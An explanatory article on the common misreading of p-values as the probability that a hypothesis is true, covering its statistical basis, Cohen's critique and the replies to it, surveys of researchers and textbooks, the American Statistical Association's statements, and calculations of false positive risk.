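# Misreading p-values as the probability that a hypothesis is true

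## What a p-value says, and why it is not the probability of the hypothesis

A p-value is a number that researchers compute from their data to judge whether chance alone could plausibly account for a result. Researchers in psychology, medicine, biology and economics all rely on it. They assume that a treatment has no effect, or that two groups do not differ, and calculate how often a result at least as large as the observed one would then occur. If such a result would be rare, they reject the assumption. This is called null hypothesis significance testing. According to a count cited in *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing* (Nickerson, 2000), about 17% of articles in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* used it between 1917 and 1929, and about 94% did in the early 1990s. Nickerson judges that arguably the most pervasive false belief about the method is that p is the probability that the hypothesis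 under test is true.

The null hypothesis is the hypothesis being tested, usually that there is no effect or no difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. The American Statistical Association adopted essentially the same definition in 2016. The significance level, or alpha, is a threshold the researcher sets before the test, usually 0.05. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is at or below alpha. Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size.

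All of these are probabilities of data, assuming that some hypothesis is true. They differ from the probability of the hypothesis itself, which is called the prior probability before the new data are taken into account and the posterior probability afterward. Reading p as the posterior probability confuses the probability of the data given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data, an error known as the transposed conditional.

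### Fisher's p-value and Neyman and Pearson's alpha

Hubbard and Bayarri (2003) explain in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's) in Classical Statistical Testing* that the single procedure taught in modern textbooks combines two methods whose inventors quarrelled for years. The p-value comes from the method of Ronald Fisher, the British statistician whose books of 1925 and 1935 brought significance tests to working scientists. Fisher computed it from the data of a single experiment and treated it as a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, with smaller values meaning stronger evidence. He wrote that a very small value left two possibilities: "Either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred or the theory is not true." He considered 5% a convenient threshold and had no objection to 2% or 1%.

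Alpha comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who from 1928 onwards recast the test as a rule for making decisions. Under their scheme, the researcher names an alternative hypothesis beside the null, fixes alpha before seeing any data, and chooses the test with the greatest power at that alpha. Alpha is the long-run rate at which the rule rejects true null hypotheses. It is a property of the rule and doesn't depend on the data, whereas the p-value changes with every new sample. With alpha at 0.05, a researcher who gets p = 0.049 and another who gets p = 0.0001 both report that they rejected the null by a procedure that wrongly rejects at most 5% of true ones.

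Neither Fisher's method nor Neyman and Pearson's gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis, and none of the three intended it to. Fisher rejected assigning probabilities to hypotheses, a practice then known as inverse probability. Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test could by itself give valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis was true. For Neyman, accepting a hypothesis meant only choosing one action over another and didn't imply believing the hypothesis.

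The merged procedure makes this misreading easy. Researchers fix alpha at 0.05, compute p and compare the two, so one number seems to serve as both evidence about the current experiment and an error rate. Combining these readings leads to the conclusion that "there is a 5% chance that this rejection is a mistake". But alpha is the share of true null hypotheses that are rejected, whereas the share of rejections that are mistakes also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true and on the power of the tests.

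### Five matched pairs

A small example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose that doctors compare a new treatment with an old one in five matched pairs of patients, and the new treatment does better in all five. The null hypothesis is that the treatments are equally good, so that each pair is a coin toss. The probability of five wins is then (1/2)^5, or 1/32, which gives p = 0.031. (This is a one-sided test, which counts only wins for the new treatment as extreme. A two-sided test would count five losses as well, and p would double to 0.06.)

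The posterior probability requires two more numbers. One is the probability of the same result if the null hypothesis is false, and for that the alternative has to be definite. Let it be that the new treatment wins 80% of the time. Five wins in a row then have a probability of 0.8^5, or 0.328. This is also the power of the test, since with five pairs nothing short of a clean sweep reaches significance. The other number is the prior. Bayes' rule combines them, with H0 for the null hypothesis, H1 for the alternative and D for the data:

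P(H0 | D) = P(D | H0) × P(H0) / ( P(D | H0) × P(H0) + P(D | H1) × P(H1) )

If the null hypothesis has a prior of 50%, its posterior is 0.031 × 0.5 divided by (0.031 × 0.5 + 0.328 × 0.5), or about 9%. If most new treatments of this sort fail, so the prior is 90%, the same calculation gives about 46%. The p-value is 0.031 in both cases, because calculating it does not involve the prior.

In both cases, the data shift the odds by the same factor, about 10.5 to 1 against the null hypothesis (0.328 divided by 0.031). That makes a strong case for the new treatment if the odds start even, but leaves roughly a toss-up if they start at nine to one in favour of the null. The p-value and the posterior are different quantities, and here they are equal only when the prior probability of the null is about 25%. Below that prior, the posterior is smaller than the p-value, so p does not always make the null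 look less probable than it is.

The choice of alternative matters as much as the prior. If a real improvement would mean winning only 60% of pairs, five wins have a probability of 0.078, and a 50% prior becomes a posterior of 29%. Nickerson gives the example of a coin that comes up heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The probability of 60 or more heads from a fair coin is 0.028, so the result is significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test. The result favours a coin that lands heads 60% of the time over a fair coin by about seven to one. But it favours the fair coin by more than 4,000 to one over a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, which would very rarely produce so few heads. If the alternative coin's bias could be any whole percentage from 1 to 99 (other than 50) with equal probability, a 50% prior for the fair coin becomes a posterior of 52.5%, so the significant result has made the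 null hypothesis slightly more probable.

In practice, a researcher with a p-value has only one of the terms in Bayes' rule. Trafimow (2003), in *Hypothesis Testing and Theory Evaluation at the Boundaries*, identifies the missing terms as the main obstacle to calculating the probability researchers want. The theorem would give it in principle, but researchers rarely know the correct values for two of its variables.

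### Cohen's argument

In the best-known attack on the misreading, *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, the psychologist Jacob Cohen (1994) suggests why trained people make the error. Researchers run a test to learn whether the null hypothesis is improbable. The test does not provide that information, but they "so much want to know what we want to know" that they believe it does. Cohen did not test this conjecture experimentally. Nickerson puts more weight on ordinary language. "The probability of obtaining this result by chance" and "the probability that this result was obtained by chance" sound alike, but the first describes a p-value and the second a posterior probability. Both explanations may well be right, and both can apply to researchers who know the definition of a p-value.

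Cohen's own record supports this. The paper lists distinguished textbook authors who made the mistake, often on the same pages as the correct definition. It also reports that the psychologist Michael Oakes, whose survey found the error almost universal among academic psychologists, had caught Cohen making it too. Even the abstract describes the common misreading incorrectly, as taking p for the probability that the null hypothesis is *false*, which would make a small p a reason to keep the null hypothesis. The body of the paper correctly describes the misreading as taking p for the probability that the null is true.

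The core of the paper is an argument about logic. The following form of reasoning, which logicians call modus tollens, is valid:

- If A, then not B.
- B.
- Therefore, not A.

If no Martian is a member of Congress, then a person who is a member of Congress is not a Martian. This inference is valid because the premise rules out anyone being both. A significance test relies on a weaker premise, that the result is *improbable* if the null hypothesis is true. Cohen shows that the same pattern of reasoning can fail with this weaker premise, using an example published by the psychologists Pollard and Richardson in 1987. If a person is American, that person is probably not a member of Congress, since so few Americans are. By the same reasoning, a person who is a member of Congress is probably not American, which is absurd even though both premises are true.

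By Bayes' rule, an observation that is improbable under one hypothesis counts against it only if the observation is more probable under some rival. Fewer than two in a million Americans are members of Congress, but no non-Americans are, so being a member doesn't count against being American. Nickerson makes the same point with ten coin tosses. Any exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability below one in a thousand if the coin is fair, but this doesn't show that the coin is biased.

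In Cohen's other example, unlike the Congress case, the evidence does count against the null hypothesis. About 2% of adults have schizophrenia. A screening test detects 95% of those who have it and correctly clears 97% of those who do not. The null hypothesis is that a given person does not have schizophrenia. A positive result has a probability of only 0.03 under the null, so by the usual convention it is "significant" and one rejects the null. But in every 1,000 people, about 29 of the 980 without schizophrenia test positive, as do 19 of the 20 with it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person who tests positive does not have schizophrenia is 0.0294 / (0.0294 + 0.0190), or 0.607.

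The pharmacologist David Colquhoun later built on the same comparison between screening and significance testing. Nickerson cites a more extreme case from prenatal testing for Down's syndrome, where the test is right 99.5% of the time and the condition affects one birth in 885. A positive result has a probability of 0.005 under the null hypothesis that the fetus does not have the condition, but after a positive result that hypothesis is still 82% probable.

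### When a small p-value is a reasonable guide

Cohen's paper drew replies at once, and the better ones accept that p is not the probability of the null hypothesis. Cortina and Dunlap (1997), in *On the Logic and Purpose of Significance Testing*, agree, but blame the people who misread p rather than the method. They then ask when a small p is still a sound practical reason to think the null improbable. They argue that the Congress example has two features that most research lacks. Nearly everybody is outside Congress, American or not, so the first premise would hold with any "if" clause. Members of Congress must also be American, so observing that someone is a member guarantees the hypothesis that the argument rejects.

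Cortina and Dunlap offer a replacement example closer to psychology. If a sample comes from a normal population, people with schizophrenia will probably not make up half of it. Half of this sample has schizophrenia, so it probably does not come from a normal population. The inference looks sensible because, as Cortina and Dunlap point out, the unexpected result is much more likely if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. They conclude that the probabilistic version of modus tollens is approximately correct when this condition holds.

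This improves on the bare syllogism, but it is not enough. In the screening example, the result is also much easier to get if the null is false, since a person with schizophrenia is about 32 times as likely to test positive as a person without it (0.95 against 0.03). It is still wrong to conclude that a person who tests positive is probably not healthy, because the prior probability of being healthy is 98%, and their condition leaves this out.

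Cortina and Dunlap discuss the screening example from the side of an employer hiring police officers, who cares about the people who test negative. Of those, 99.9% don't have schizophrenia. Without the test, the employer would hire 20 people with schizophrenia in every 1,000, and with it about one. The arithmetic is right, and the test is plainly useful to that employer. But its usefulness doesn't make its p-value the posterior probability of the null hypothesis. The 99.9% is that probability after a non-significant result, and calculating it also requires Bayes' rule and the 2% base rate.

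The dispute is therefore about which priors are typical. Nickerson cites other critics who objected that null hypotheses in psychology seldom have a prior probability of 98%. Nickerson largely agrees, and says a small p can stand in for a small posterior if the alternative is at least as probable as the null beforehand and the result is much more probable under the alternative. Nickerson gives the following posterior probabilities for the null hypothesis when its prior is exactly 50%.

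| Probability of the result if the alternative is true | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

In the lower rows, a p of 0.05 is off by at most a factor of two, and a p of 0.001 is good evidence almost anywhere. However, these calculations treat the data as "a result at least this extreme". A result with a p of exactly 0.05 is the least extreme of these results, so it is weaker evidence than it appears in the first column.

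Whether 50% is a fair prior is harder to settle. Nickerson defends it on the grounds that people do not usually run an experiment unless they think the null hypothesis is probably wrong. That may describe researchers' hopes better than their field's track record. It is also hard to reconcile with a remark Nickerson quotes from the statisticians James Berger and Thomas Sellke, who asked who would be convinced by a study that began with a 10% prior for its null hypothesis and reported a posterior of 5%. Krueger (2001) observes in *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing. On the Survival of a Flawed Method* that critics attack the method's logic, defenders stress its practical value, and both rely on unstated Bayesian assumptions, which closely describes the exchange over Cohen.

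In a more recent reply, *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, Widaman (2023) tries to rescue the syllogism by arguing that Cohen put the word "probably" in the wrong premise. On his account, researchers reason that if the null hypothesis is true, the predicted outcome *will not* occur, that it probably did occur, and that the null is therefore very unlikely. This form is better, but it does not describe a significance test. In the example of the five pairs, the first premise would be that equally good treatments never produce five straight wins, but they do so once in 32 trials. The second would be that the five wins probably happened, but nobody doubts that they happened, only what produced them.

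Widaman also rejects the misreading, and insists that a test never gives the probability of the null hypothesis, which is either true or false and so has a probability of one or zero. Many statisticians would disagree that the probability must be one or zero, since they use probability to express how confident one should be in a claim that is already true or false. This disagreement affects whether a posterior probability is worth computing, but on either view p is not the probability of the hypothesis.

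Hagen (1997), in *In Praise of the Null Hypothesis Statistical Test*, rejected Cohen's case more completely, including the charge of bad logic and the claim that a null hypothesis of *exactly* zero effect is practically always false, so that a large enough sample will always lead to its rejection. Cohen's evidence for that claim was an unpublished study by Paul Meehl and David Lykken, who cross-tabulated 15 facts about 57,000 Minnesota high school students, such as their fathers' occupations and their religious preferences, and found that all 105 pairings were statistically significant. According to Nickerson, Hagen replied that the null hypothesis is that two samples come from the same population, not that the samples are identical. That is true, but Cohen's claim was already about populations. A better answer, which Cohen partly concedes, is that an exact zero is credible in some randomised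 experiments, such as a trial of a pill that does nothing.

Where Cohen is right about this, the null hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, and its posterior probability is also zero, whatever the p-value. The screening example, with its prior of 98%, is then a poor model for such research, and the researcher learns nothing new by rejecting the null. Cortina and Dunlap reply that the test is still useful, because data that rule out a correlation of zero in favour of a positive one rule out every negative correlation even more firmly. The researcher learns the direction of the effect, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

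## Surveys of researchers, teachers and textbooks, and attempts at correction

Cohen's evidence that nearly everyone misreads p came from a survey that Michael Oakes published in 1986, and many later surveys are based on its design. Oakes asked 70 British lecturers, research fellows and postgraduates, all with at least two years of research experience, to imagine an experiment testing whether a treatment alters performance on a task. The experiment compares 20 treated people with 20 untreated ones, and a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, gives p = 0.01. The respondents then marked six statements about this result, all of them false, as true or false, where "false" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the result.

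Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, gave the same statements to 44 psychology students who had passed at least one statistics course, 39 psychologists who did not teach statistics, and 30 people who taught statistics, some of them advanced students who tutored beginners. All were at six German universities. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) compares the two surveys. The figures are the percentages of each group who marked a statement as true.

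| Statement | British psychologists (70) | German students (44) | German psychologists not teaching statistics (39) | German statistics teachers (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You have absolutely disproved the null hypothesis | 1 | 34 | 15 | 10 |
| You have found the probability of the null hypothesis | 36 | 32 | 26 | 17 |
| You have absolutely proved the experimental hypothesis | 6 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
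| You can deduce the probability of the experimental hypothesis | 66 | 59 | 33 | 33 |
| You know the probability that rejecting the null is the wrong decision | 86 | 68 | 67 | 73 |
| Repeats of the experiment would be significant 99% of the time | 60 | 41 | 49 | 37 |
| *Accepted at least one statement* | 97 | 100 | 90 | 80 |

The claims of proof are false because a true null hypothesis still gives a p-value of 0.01 or less in one experiment in a hundred. The claims about the probability of either hypothesis confuse the probability of the data given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data, an error called the transposed conditional. Respondents could not calculate the probability of a hypothesis because they had no prior probability and no specific alternative hypothesis.

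The most popular statement, about a wrong decision, is the same error in other words. Rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake only if the null is true, so the probability that a rejection is mistaken is the posterior probability of the null. Respondents may have taken the statement for a description of alpha, the explanation favoured in The Research's *Hypothesis testing and confidence interval misinterpretations among psychology researchers and students*, an online review of 32 studies. But alpha is the probability of rejecting the null when it is true, and the statement doesn't include that condition. The statistics teachers did no better on it than their students.

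The claim that 99% of repeats would be significant confuses p with the chance of replication. Gigerenzer (2018), in *Statistical Rituals*, gives the example of an experiment with 50% power. If the effect is real, half of all exact repeats will be significant, and if the null is true, 5% will be. Neither figure depends on the p-value of the first experiment. In 2004, Gigerenzer and his co-authors mistakenly wrote that one could make the claim only if one knew that the null was true, when in fact significant repeats would then be rare.

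### What the totals count

Cohen wrote that 68 of Oakes's 70 psychologists made the transposed conditional error, but Oakes's data do not support that number. According to The Research, three of the 70 rejected all six statements, so 67 (96%) accepted at least one. Oakes also asked which statements matched the usual interpretation of significance, and only two people got both tasks entirely right. Cohen's 68, and the 97% that later authors repeat, probably come from that result. Either way, the figure counts everyone who made any error, including the one about replication.

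The transposed conditional error was common among the psychologists Oakes surveyed, but how many made it depends on which statements count. If the statement about a wrong decision is included, at least 60 did, since 86% accepted that statement. Without it, the figure is at least 46, the number who thought they could deduce the probability of the experimental hypothesis. Only a minority, 25, made the plainest form of the error by saying that the test had found the probability of the null hypothesis.

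The answers are also inconsistent. Either there is a difference between the groups or there isn't, so anyone who knows the probability of one hypothesis knows the probability of the other. Yet at least 21 of Oakes's respondents accepted the statement about the experimental hypothesis and rejected the one about the null. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that researchers care more about the experimental hypothesis and so want its probability more. The wording may also matter, because "can deduce", in the statement about the experimental hypothesis, leaves more room for further information than "have found", in the one about the null. Some of these respondents were probably not expressing a settled belief about p.

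This is hard to sort out because respondents had to choose true or false, with no "I don't know" option, and every statement was false. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana criticised both features in 2016, in a reply to a similar questionnaire about confidence intervals, because such a format cannot distinguish misconceptions from guesses. This has a large effect on the headline totals, since someone who tossed a coin for each of the six statements would accept at least one 98% of the time. Respondents clearly weren't answering at random, since 1% of Oakes's group accepted one statement and 86% another, but "97% made an error" makes the result sound much worse than it is, and the figures for single statements are more informative.

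The samples were small and not random. Five statistics teachers (17%) accepted the statement about the null, as did 14 of the 44 students (32%). Groups of this size often differ by that much by chance.

Oakes's scenario also gives the wrong degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. It says 18, but a test comparing two groups of 20 has 38. The other printed figures, t = 2.7 and p = 0.01, are correct for 38 degrees of freedom (with 18, p would be about 0.015). The error seems not to have affected how people answered. When Ziyang Lyu, Kaiping Peng and Chuan-Peng Hu corrected it for a 2018 survey of psychologists and students in China, 203 of 209 graduate students and 29 of 31 people with doctorates still accepted at least one false statement.

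### Other countries and other professions

For *Interpretation of the p value*, the largest of these surveys, Badenes-Ribera, Frías-Navarro and colleagues (2015) e-mailed 4,066 academic psychologists in Spain and received 418 replies. When told that a study had found p = 0.001, 58% agreed that this determined the probability of the null hypothesis. The 67 who worked in research methodology agreed just as often. Only 6% rejected all five statements that the survey grouped under this fallacy.

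Two of the questions in the Spanish survey are flawed. One statement put the probability of the null hypothesis, given the data, at 0.01, although the p-value in the scenario was 0.001. 31% accepted this statement, but anyone who believed that p *is* that probability should have rejected it. The survey also counted as correct the claim that p = 0.001 makes it possible to conclude that the differences "are not due to chance". The methodologists did worse on this item than on the definition of p. Badenes-Ribera and colleagues describe this as a problem of comprehension, but some of the methodologists may have thought the claim too strong.

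About 10% of the Spanish academics replied. In a similar survey in Italy and Chile, about 7% replied, and among those who did, 28% of methodologists and 23% of other psychologists accepted the statement about the null. Gigerenzer argues that people who know statistics are more likely to reply, so such surveys probably understate the problem. That is plausible, but no one has checked it. Across the surveys in Gigerenzer's review, acceptance of this statement ranges from 17% to 68% depending on the group, which is too wide a range to give a single rate for psychologists.

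The misreading extends beyond psychology. In *Beyond psychology* (2020), Lyu, Xu and colleagues surveyed 1,479 students and researchers from eight disciplines in China, recruited through social media. About 90% misinterpreted p-values and confidence intervals, and even people in mathematics and statistics made mistakes, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers across disciplines 'fail to understand' p-values* (2020). Lyu and colleagues randomly gave each respondent either a significant or a non-significant result. The Research, which reanalysed the psychologists' answers, found that performance on the p-value questions differed substantially between the two versions.

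Gigerenzer reviews three studies that asked doctors simpler questions. In 2013 Anderson, Williams and Schulkin reported on 4,713 American doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology, with a response rate of 95%. Asked whether the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is correct, 46% said true, 42% said false and 12% did not answer. Those who answered did about as well as they would have by guessing. Even so, 63% rated their own statistical literacy as adequate.

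In a 2011 survey, Westover, Westover and Bianchi asked 246 doctors at three American hospitals what a p-value below 0.05 had shown. Only 6% chose the correct answer, "none of the above", while 87% chose answers saying that the null hypothesis was *probably* false, that the alternative was *probably* true, or both. Those conclusions are often right in practice, if the alternative was reasonably likely beforehand and the test had decent power, but the p-value alone does not show them.

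Professional statisticians do better, but they also make mistakes. Lecoutre, Poitevineau and Lecoutre (2003) gave French psychologists and statisticians from pharmaceutical companies the results of an imaginary drug trial, in versions that combined a significant or non-significant test with a large or small effect. When the effect was significant but small, the psychologists were more impressed by the drug than the statisticians were. The statisticians made errors too, as the paper's title, *Even statisticians are not immune to misinterpretations of Null Hypothesis Tests*, indicates. But the experiment mainly tested whether people confuse significance with the size of an effect, so it doesn't show how often statisticians mistake a p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true.

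### What the textbooks teach

Many respondents may have answered as their textbooks taught them. J. P. Guilford's *Fundamental Statistics in Psychology and Education*, first published in 1942, was probably the field's most widely read statistics textbook for two decades. Gigerenzer and colleagues show that Guilford sometimes correctly described the significance level as the probability of extreme deviations from chance, but elsewhere wrote, incorrectly, that "we obtained directly the probabilities that the null hypothesis was plausible". In his 1975 textbook, Jum Nunnally told students that a result significant at the 0.05 level gave odds of 95 out of 100 that the difference would hold up in future studies. The Research's *Hypothesis testing and confidence interval misinterpretations in textbooks* reports that Haller and Krauss counted eight different interpretations of a significant result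 within three pages of Nunnally's book.

Newer textbooks are not much better. *Failing Grade* (Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-sellers in the United States and Canada. Of those that defined or explained statistical significance, 89% did so incorrectly. The researchers conclude that students who misinterpret significance may be "accurately recalling incorrect pedagogy" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Textbook Analysis Uncovers Erroneous Explanations of Statistical Significance*).

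The 89% figure depends on a strict standard. The most common mistake was to define a significant result as one that is unlikely to be due to chance, which Cassidy and colleagues call the odds-against-chance fallacy. *Failing grade, or a C+?* (2019), a blog post that otherwise praises the study, tentatively defends such definitions. They are close to the correct definition, and Nickerson blamed this kind of similarity for much of the confusion. But they still transpose the conditional, and a beginner cannot tell what the textbook's author may have meant.

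### Attempts to teach the difference

Warnings seem to do little to prevent the error. Ruma Falk and Charles Greenbaum (1995) tested 53 psychology students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who had taken two courses in statistics and probability. In a further course, the students had read a 1966 article by David Bakan that warns against this misreading. Falk and Greenbaum asked them what a significant result means. The options were that the test had proved the null hypothesis false, proved the alternative true, shown the null to be improbable, or shown the alternative to be probable. Unlike Oakes, they also offered "none of the answers is correct", which was the right answer, and only seven students (13%) chose it. There was no comparison group, so the article may have helped a little, but most of its readers still got the question wrong.

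A Danish survey from 1987 suggests what ordinary training does. Wulff and colleagues asked a random sample of 148 doctors, and 97 participants in a postgraduate course on research methods, what it means if a new treatment is significantly better than a placebo. Gigerenzer gives the results:

| Answer | Random sample | Course participants |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment is proved to be better | 20% | 6% |
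| The probability of the null hypothesis is below 0.05 | 51% | 54% |
| Don't know | 18% | 2% |
| Correct definition | 13% | 39% |

The course participants were three times as likely as the first group to pick the correct definition, but just as likely to pick the transposed conditional. Fewer of them claimed proof or admitted that they did not know. The two groups were made up of different people, and the second was mostly junior hospital doctors, so the course may not have caused the difference. Still, the pattern fits the German surveys, in which claims of proof were the easiest errors to spot.

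Gigerenzer and colleagues propose teaching Bayes' rule alongside the significance test, so that students see which tool gives the probability of a hypothesis and what inputs that tool needs. Few psychology textbooks have done this. William Hays included a chapter on Bayesian statistics in a popular textbook in the 1960s, and later told Gigerenzer that the publisher had pressed him to remove it because it wanted the book to teach a single method as a recipe.

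Another approach is to have students simulate the null hypothesis. A computer generates thousands of data sets with no effect, and the students count how many give a result at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value, and the exercise builds in the condition that the null is true. *Understanding significance tests (simulation-based)* (Rößner, Binder and Ufer, 2025) describes a course for gifted students taught this way. Afterwards the students could explain in qualitative terms what a p-value below the significance level means, but many still assumed that a significant effect was a relevant one.

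### The American Statistical Association steps in

Journal editors have tried to change how researchers report results, with mixed success. When Geoffrey Loftus became editor of *Memory & Cognition* in 1993, he asked authors for graphs and confidence intervals in place of routine p-values. He later complained to Gigerenzer that many researchers insisted on keeping their p-values and became anxious about giving them up. In 2015 *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, then edited by David Trafimow, banned significance tests.

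By then the American Statistical Association was already preparing a statement. In 2014 the statistician George Cobb had asked on its discussion forum why so many colleges teach p = 0.05, and answered that journals and scientists still use it. Scientists use it, Cobb went on, because that is what their colleges taught them. The association had never before taken a position on a specific matter of statistical practice. It consulted more than two dozen experts, who disagreed about a good deal, and in 2016 it published six principles:

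1. P-values can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model.
2. They do not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
3. Whether p passes a threshold should not by itself decide a scientific conclusion or a policy.
4. Proper inference requires full reporting, including of the analyses that researchers tried and did not use.
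5. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect or its importance.
6. By itself, a p-value is not a good measure of evidence about a model or hypothesis.

The second principle rejects both the misreading and the textbook definition of p as the probability that the result was due to chance. The sixth does more than correct a mistake, because it contradicts Fisher, who treated p as a measure of evidence. It is justified on the grounds that evidence also depends on the alternative hypothesis, as in the example of the coin that landed heads 60 times in 100.

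The statement did not say what researchers should do instead, and the association's members soon disagreed about this. In 2019 its journal *The American Statistician* published a special issue of 43 papers. In the editorial, Ronald Wasserstein, Allen Schirm and Nicole Lazar urged researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". Wasserstein was the association's executive director, so readers could easily mistake the editorial for official policy. The association's president, Karen Kafadar, convened a task force to clarify matters. According to the summary in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), the task force's 2021 statement held that p-values and significance tests remain valid tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

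Both sides agree on what a p-value is, but they disagree about whether enough people can learn to interpret it properly. The surveys give some support to those who doubt it. In 2019, Robert Calin-Jageman and Geoff Cumming argued for a ban, partly because even highly trained researchers misread p-values.

Confidence intervals, the favourite replacement for p-values, are also widely misread. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Many people think it means that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in the particular interval they are looking at, an error similar to the transposed conditional. In a Dutch survey modelled on Oakes's, only 3% of researchers rejected all six false statements about confidence intervals. Coin-tossing would again produce a similar result, so the survey doesn't show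 that intervals are misread more than p-values, but it gives no reason to expect that switching to them would cure the misreading.

A more modest proposal is to report p on a different scale. The S-value, measured in bits, is the number of consecutive heads from a fair coin that would be as surprising as the result. A p of 0.05 becomes 4.3 bits, a little more surprising than four heads in a row. The S-value carries the same information as p, but readers are unlikely to mistake 4.3 for the probability of a hypothesis, because probabilities can't exceed 1.

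Patra and Jha conclude that practice has changed much less than the advice. They cite a study of biomedical papers from 1990 to 2015, in which 96% of the abstracts that reported p-values had at least one at or below 0.05. They also cite a 2026 extension, which found that the corresponding share of papers stayed between 94% and 98% from 1998 to 2025. These figures measure what researchers publish rather than what they believe, since even a researcher who understood p-values would still face journals that prefer significant results.

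## Calculations of how often a significant result is a false positive

Journals prefer significant results, so readers of the literature need to know how many of those results are false positives. The best-known calculation, by the epidemiologist Ioannidis (2005) in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, covers a whole field of research at once. It uses R, the prior odds that a tested relationship is real, which is the ratio of real to nonexistent relationships among those the field tests. If R is 1, half of the tested relationships are real, and if R is 0.1, one in eleven is.

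Let 1 − β be the power, so that β is the probability of missing a real effect. For each relationship that doesn't exist, the tests produce α false positives on average, and the R real ones produce (1 − β)R true positives. The share of significant findings that are true is therefore

(1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α) = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

The false positive risk is the probability that the null hypothesis is true given a significant result. Bayes' rule gives this probability, using the share of real effects in a field as the prior.

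In one of Ioannidis's examples, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and ten of the links are real. With 60% power, a significant result raises the probability of a link from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000, so the link is still almost certainly false. But real effects are this rare in few fields. True findings outnumber false ones whenever (1 − β)R is greater than α, where 1 − β is the power and R is the ratio of real effects to nulls. With 80% power and alpha at 0.05, this requires slightly more than one real effect for every 16 nulls. To conclude that most findings are false, Ioannidis must assume lower power, rarer real effects or some further source of error.

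The further source is bias. Ioannidis defines u as the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway, for instance because they tried several analyses and kept the best. Bias turns a share u of the missed effects into findings, and the same share of the correct negatives:

((1 − β)R + uβR) / ((1 − β)R + uβR + α + u(1 − α))

Here are two of the cases in Ioannidis's table, together with what the first formula gives for the same studies without bias.

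| Type of study | Power | R | u | Findings that are true, without bias | Findings that are true, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run randomised trial | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 | 94% | 85% |
| Exploratory epidemiological study | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 62% | 20% |

Without bias, most findings of the exploratory study would be true. Ioannidis chose the values of u as plausible illustrations and did not measure them, so the table can't prove that most published findings are false, although he describes that conclusion as proven.

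Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but argue that the model is partly circular. It treats a p-value of 0.001 only as "significant", and its bias term, u, drastically weakens the evidence from every study. When u is 0.10, at least a tenth of true null hypotheses produce findings, so a finding cannot raise the odds that a hypothesis is true more than tenfold, however small its p-value. They point out that the only designs in the table whose findings have more than a 50% probability of being true are those that started at 50% or higher.

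In *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, Ioannidis (2007) answers that the formulas accept any alpha, that the examples give probabilities of a finding being true from 0.1% to 85%, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The last point is a good reason not to assume very small p-values. The range is a weaker reply, because much of it comes from the priors that Ioannidis assigned. Some limit on what one study can show is reasonable, since a tiny p-value doesn't rule out a badly run study, but the limit depends entirely on the bias term, u.

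Goodman and Greenland also reject the claim that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams pursue the same question. Suppose that ten teams test the same relationship with 80% power, no bias and even prior odds. If we know only that at least one team got a significant result, the probability that the relationship is real is 71%, compared with 94% after a significant result from a single study. But 94% of all the significant results that such teams produce are still true. Ioannidis's formula for several teams gives the 71%, and Goodman and Greenland are right that it does not show a fall in the share of significant results that are true.

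### Colquhoun's 1,000 tests

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates how often significant results are false positives in the absence of bias. The calculation assumes that researchers assign treatments at random, choose a single outcome in advance and meet every assumption of the test. Suppose they test 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the 100. With alpha at 0.05, they also get significant results for 45 of the 900 that have no effect. Of the 125 significant results, 45 (36%) are false positives. Colquhoun calls this percentage the false discovery rate. The arithmetic is the same as in Cohen's screening example, with drugs in place of patients.

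If half of the drugs work, there are 400 true positives and 25 false ones, so the risk is only 6%. The risk rises when the tests have less power, because there are fewer true positives but just as many false ones.

| Power | False positive risk if half the effects are real | False positive risk if a tenth are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 69% |

The bottom row is realistic for some fields. Colquhoun cites a 2013 estimate by Katherine Button and colleagues that the median power of neuroscience studies lies between about 8% and 31%.

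### "At or below 0.05" and "equal to 0.05"

The 6% in the table does not justify the misreading, even though it is close to 5% for good tests of promising ideas. Like Nickerson's similar figures, it covers all significant results, and a p-value of 0.047 is weaker evidence than most of them. Colquhoun argues that to interpret such a result, one should look only at experiments with similar p-values.

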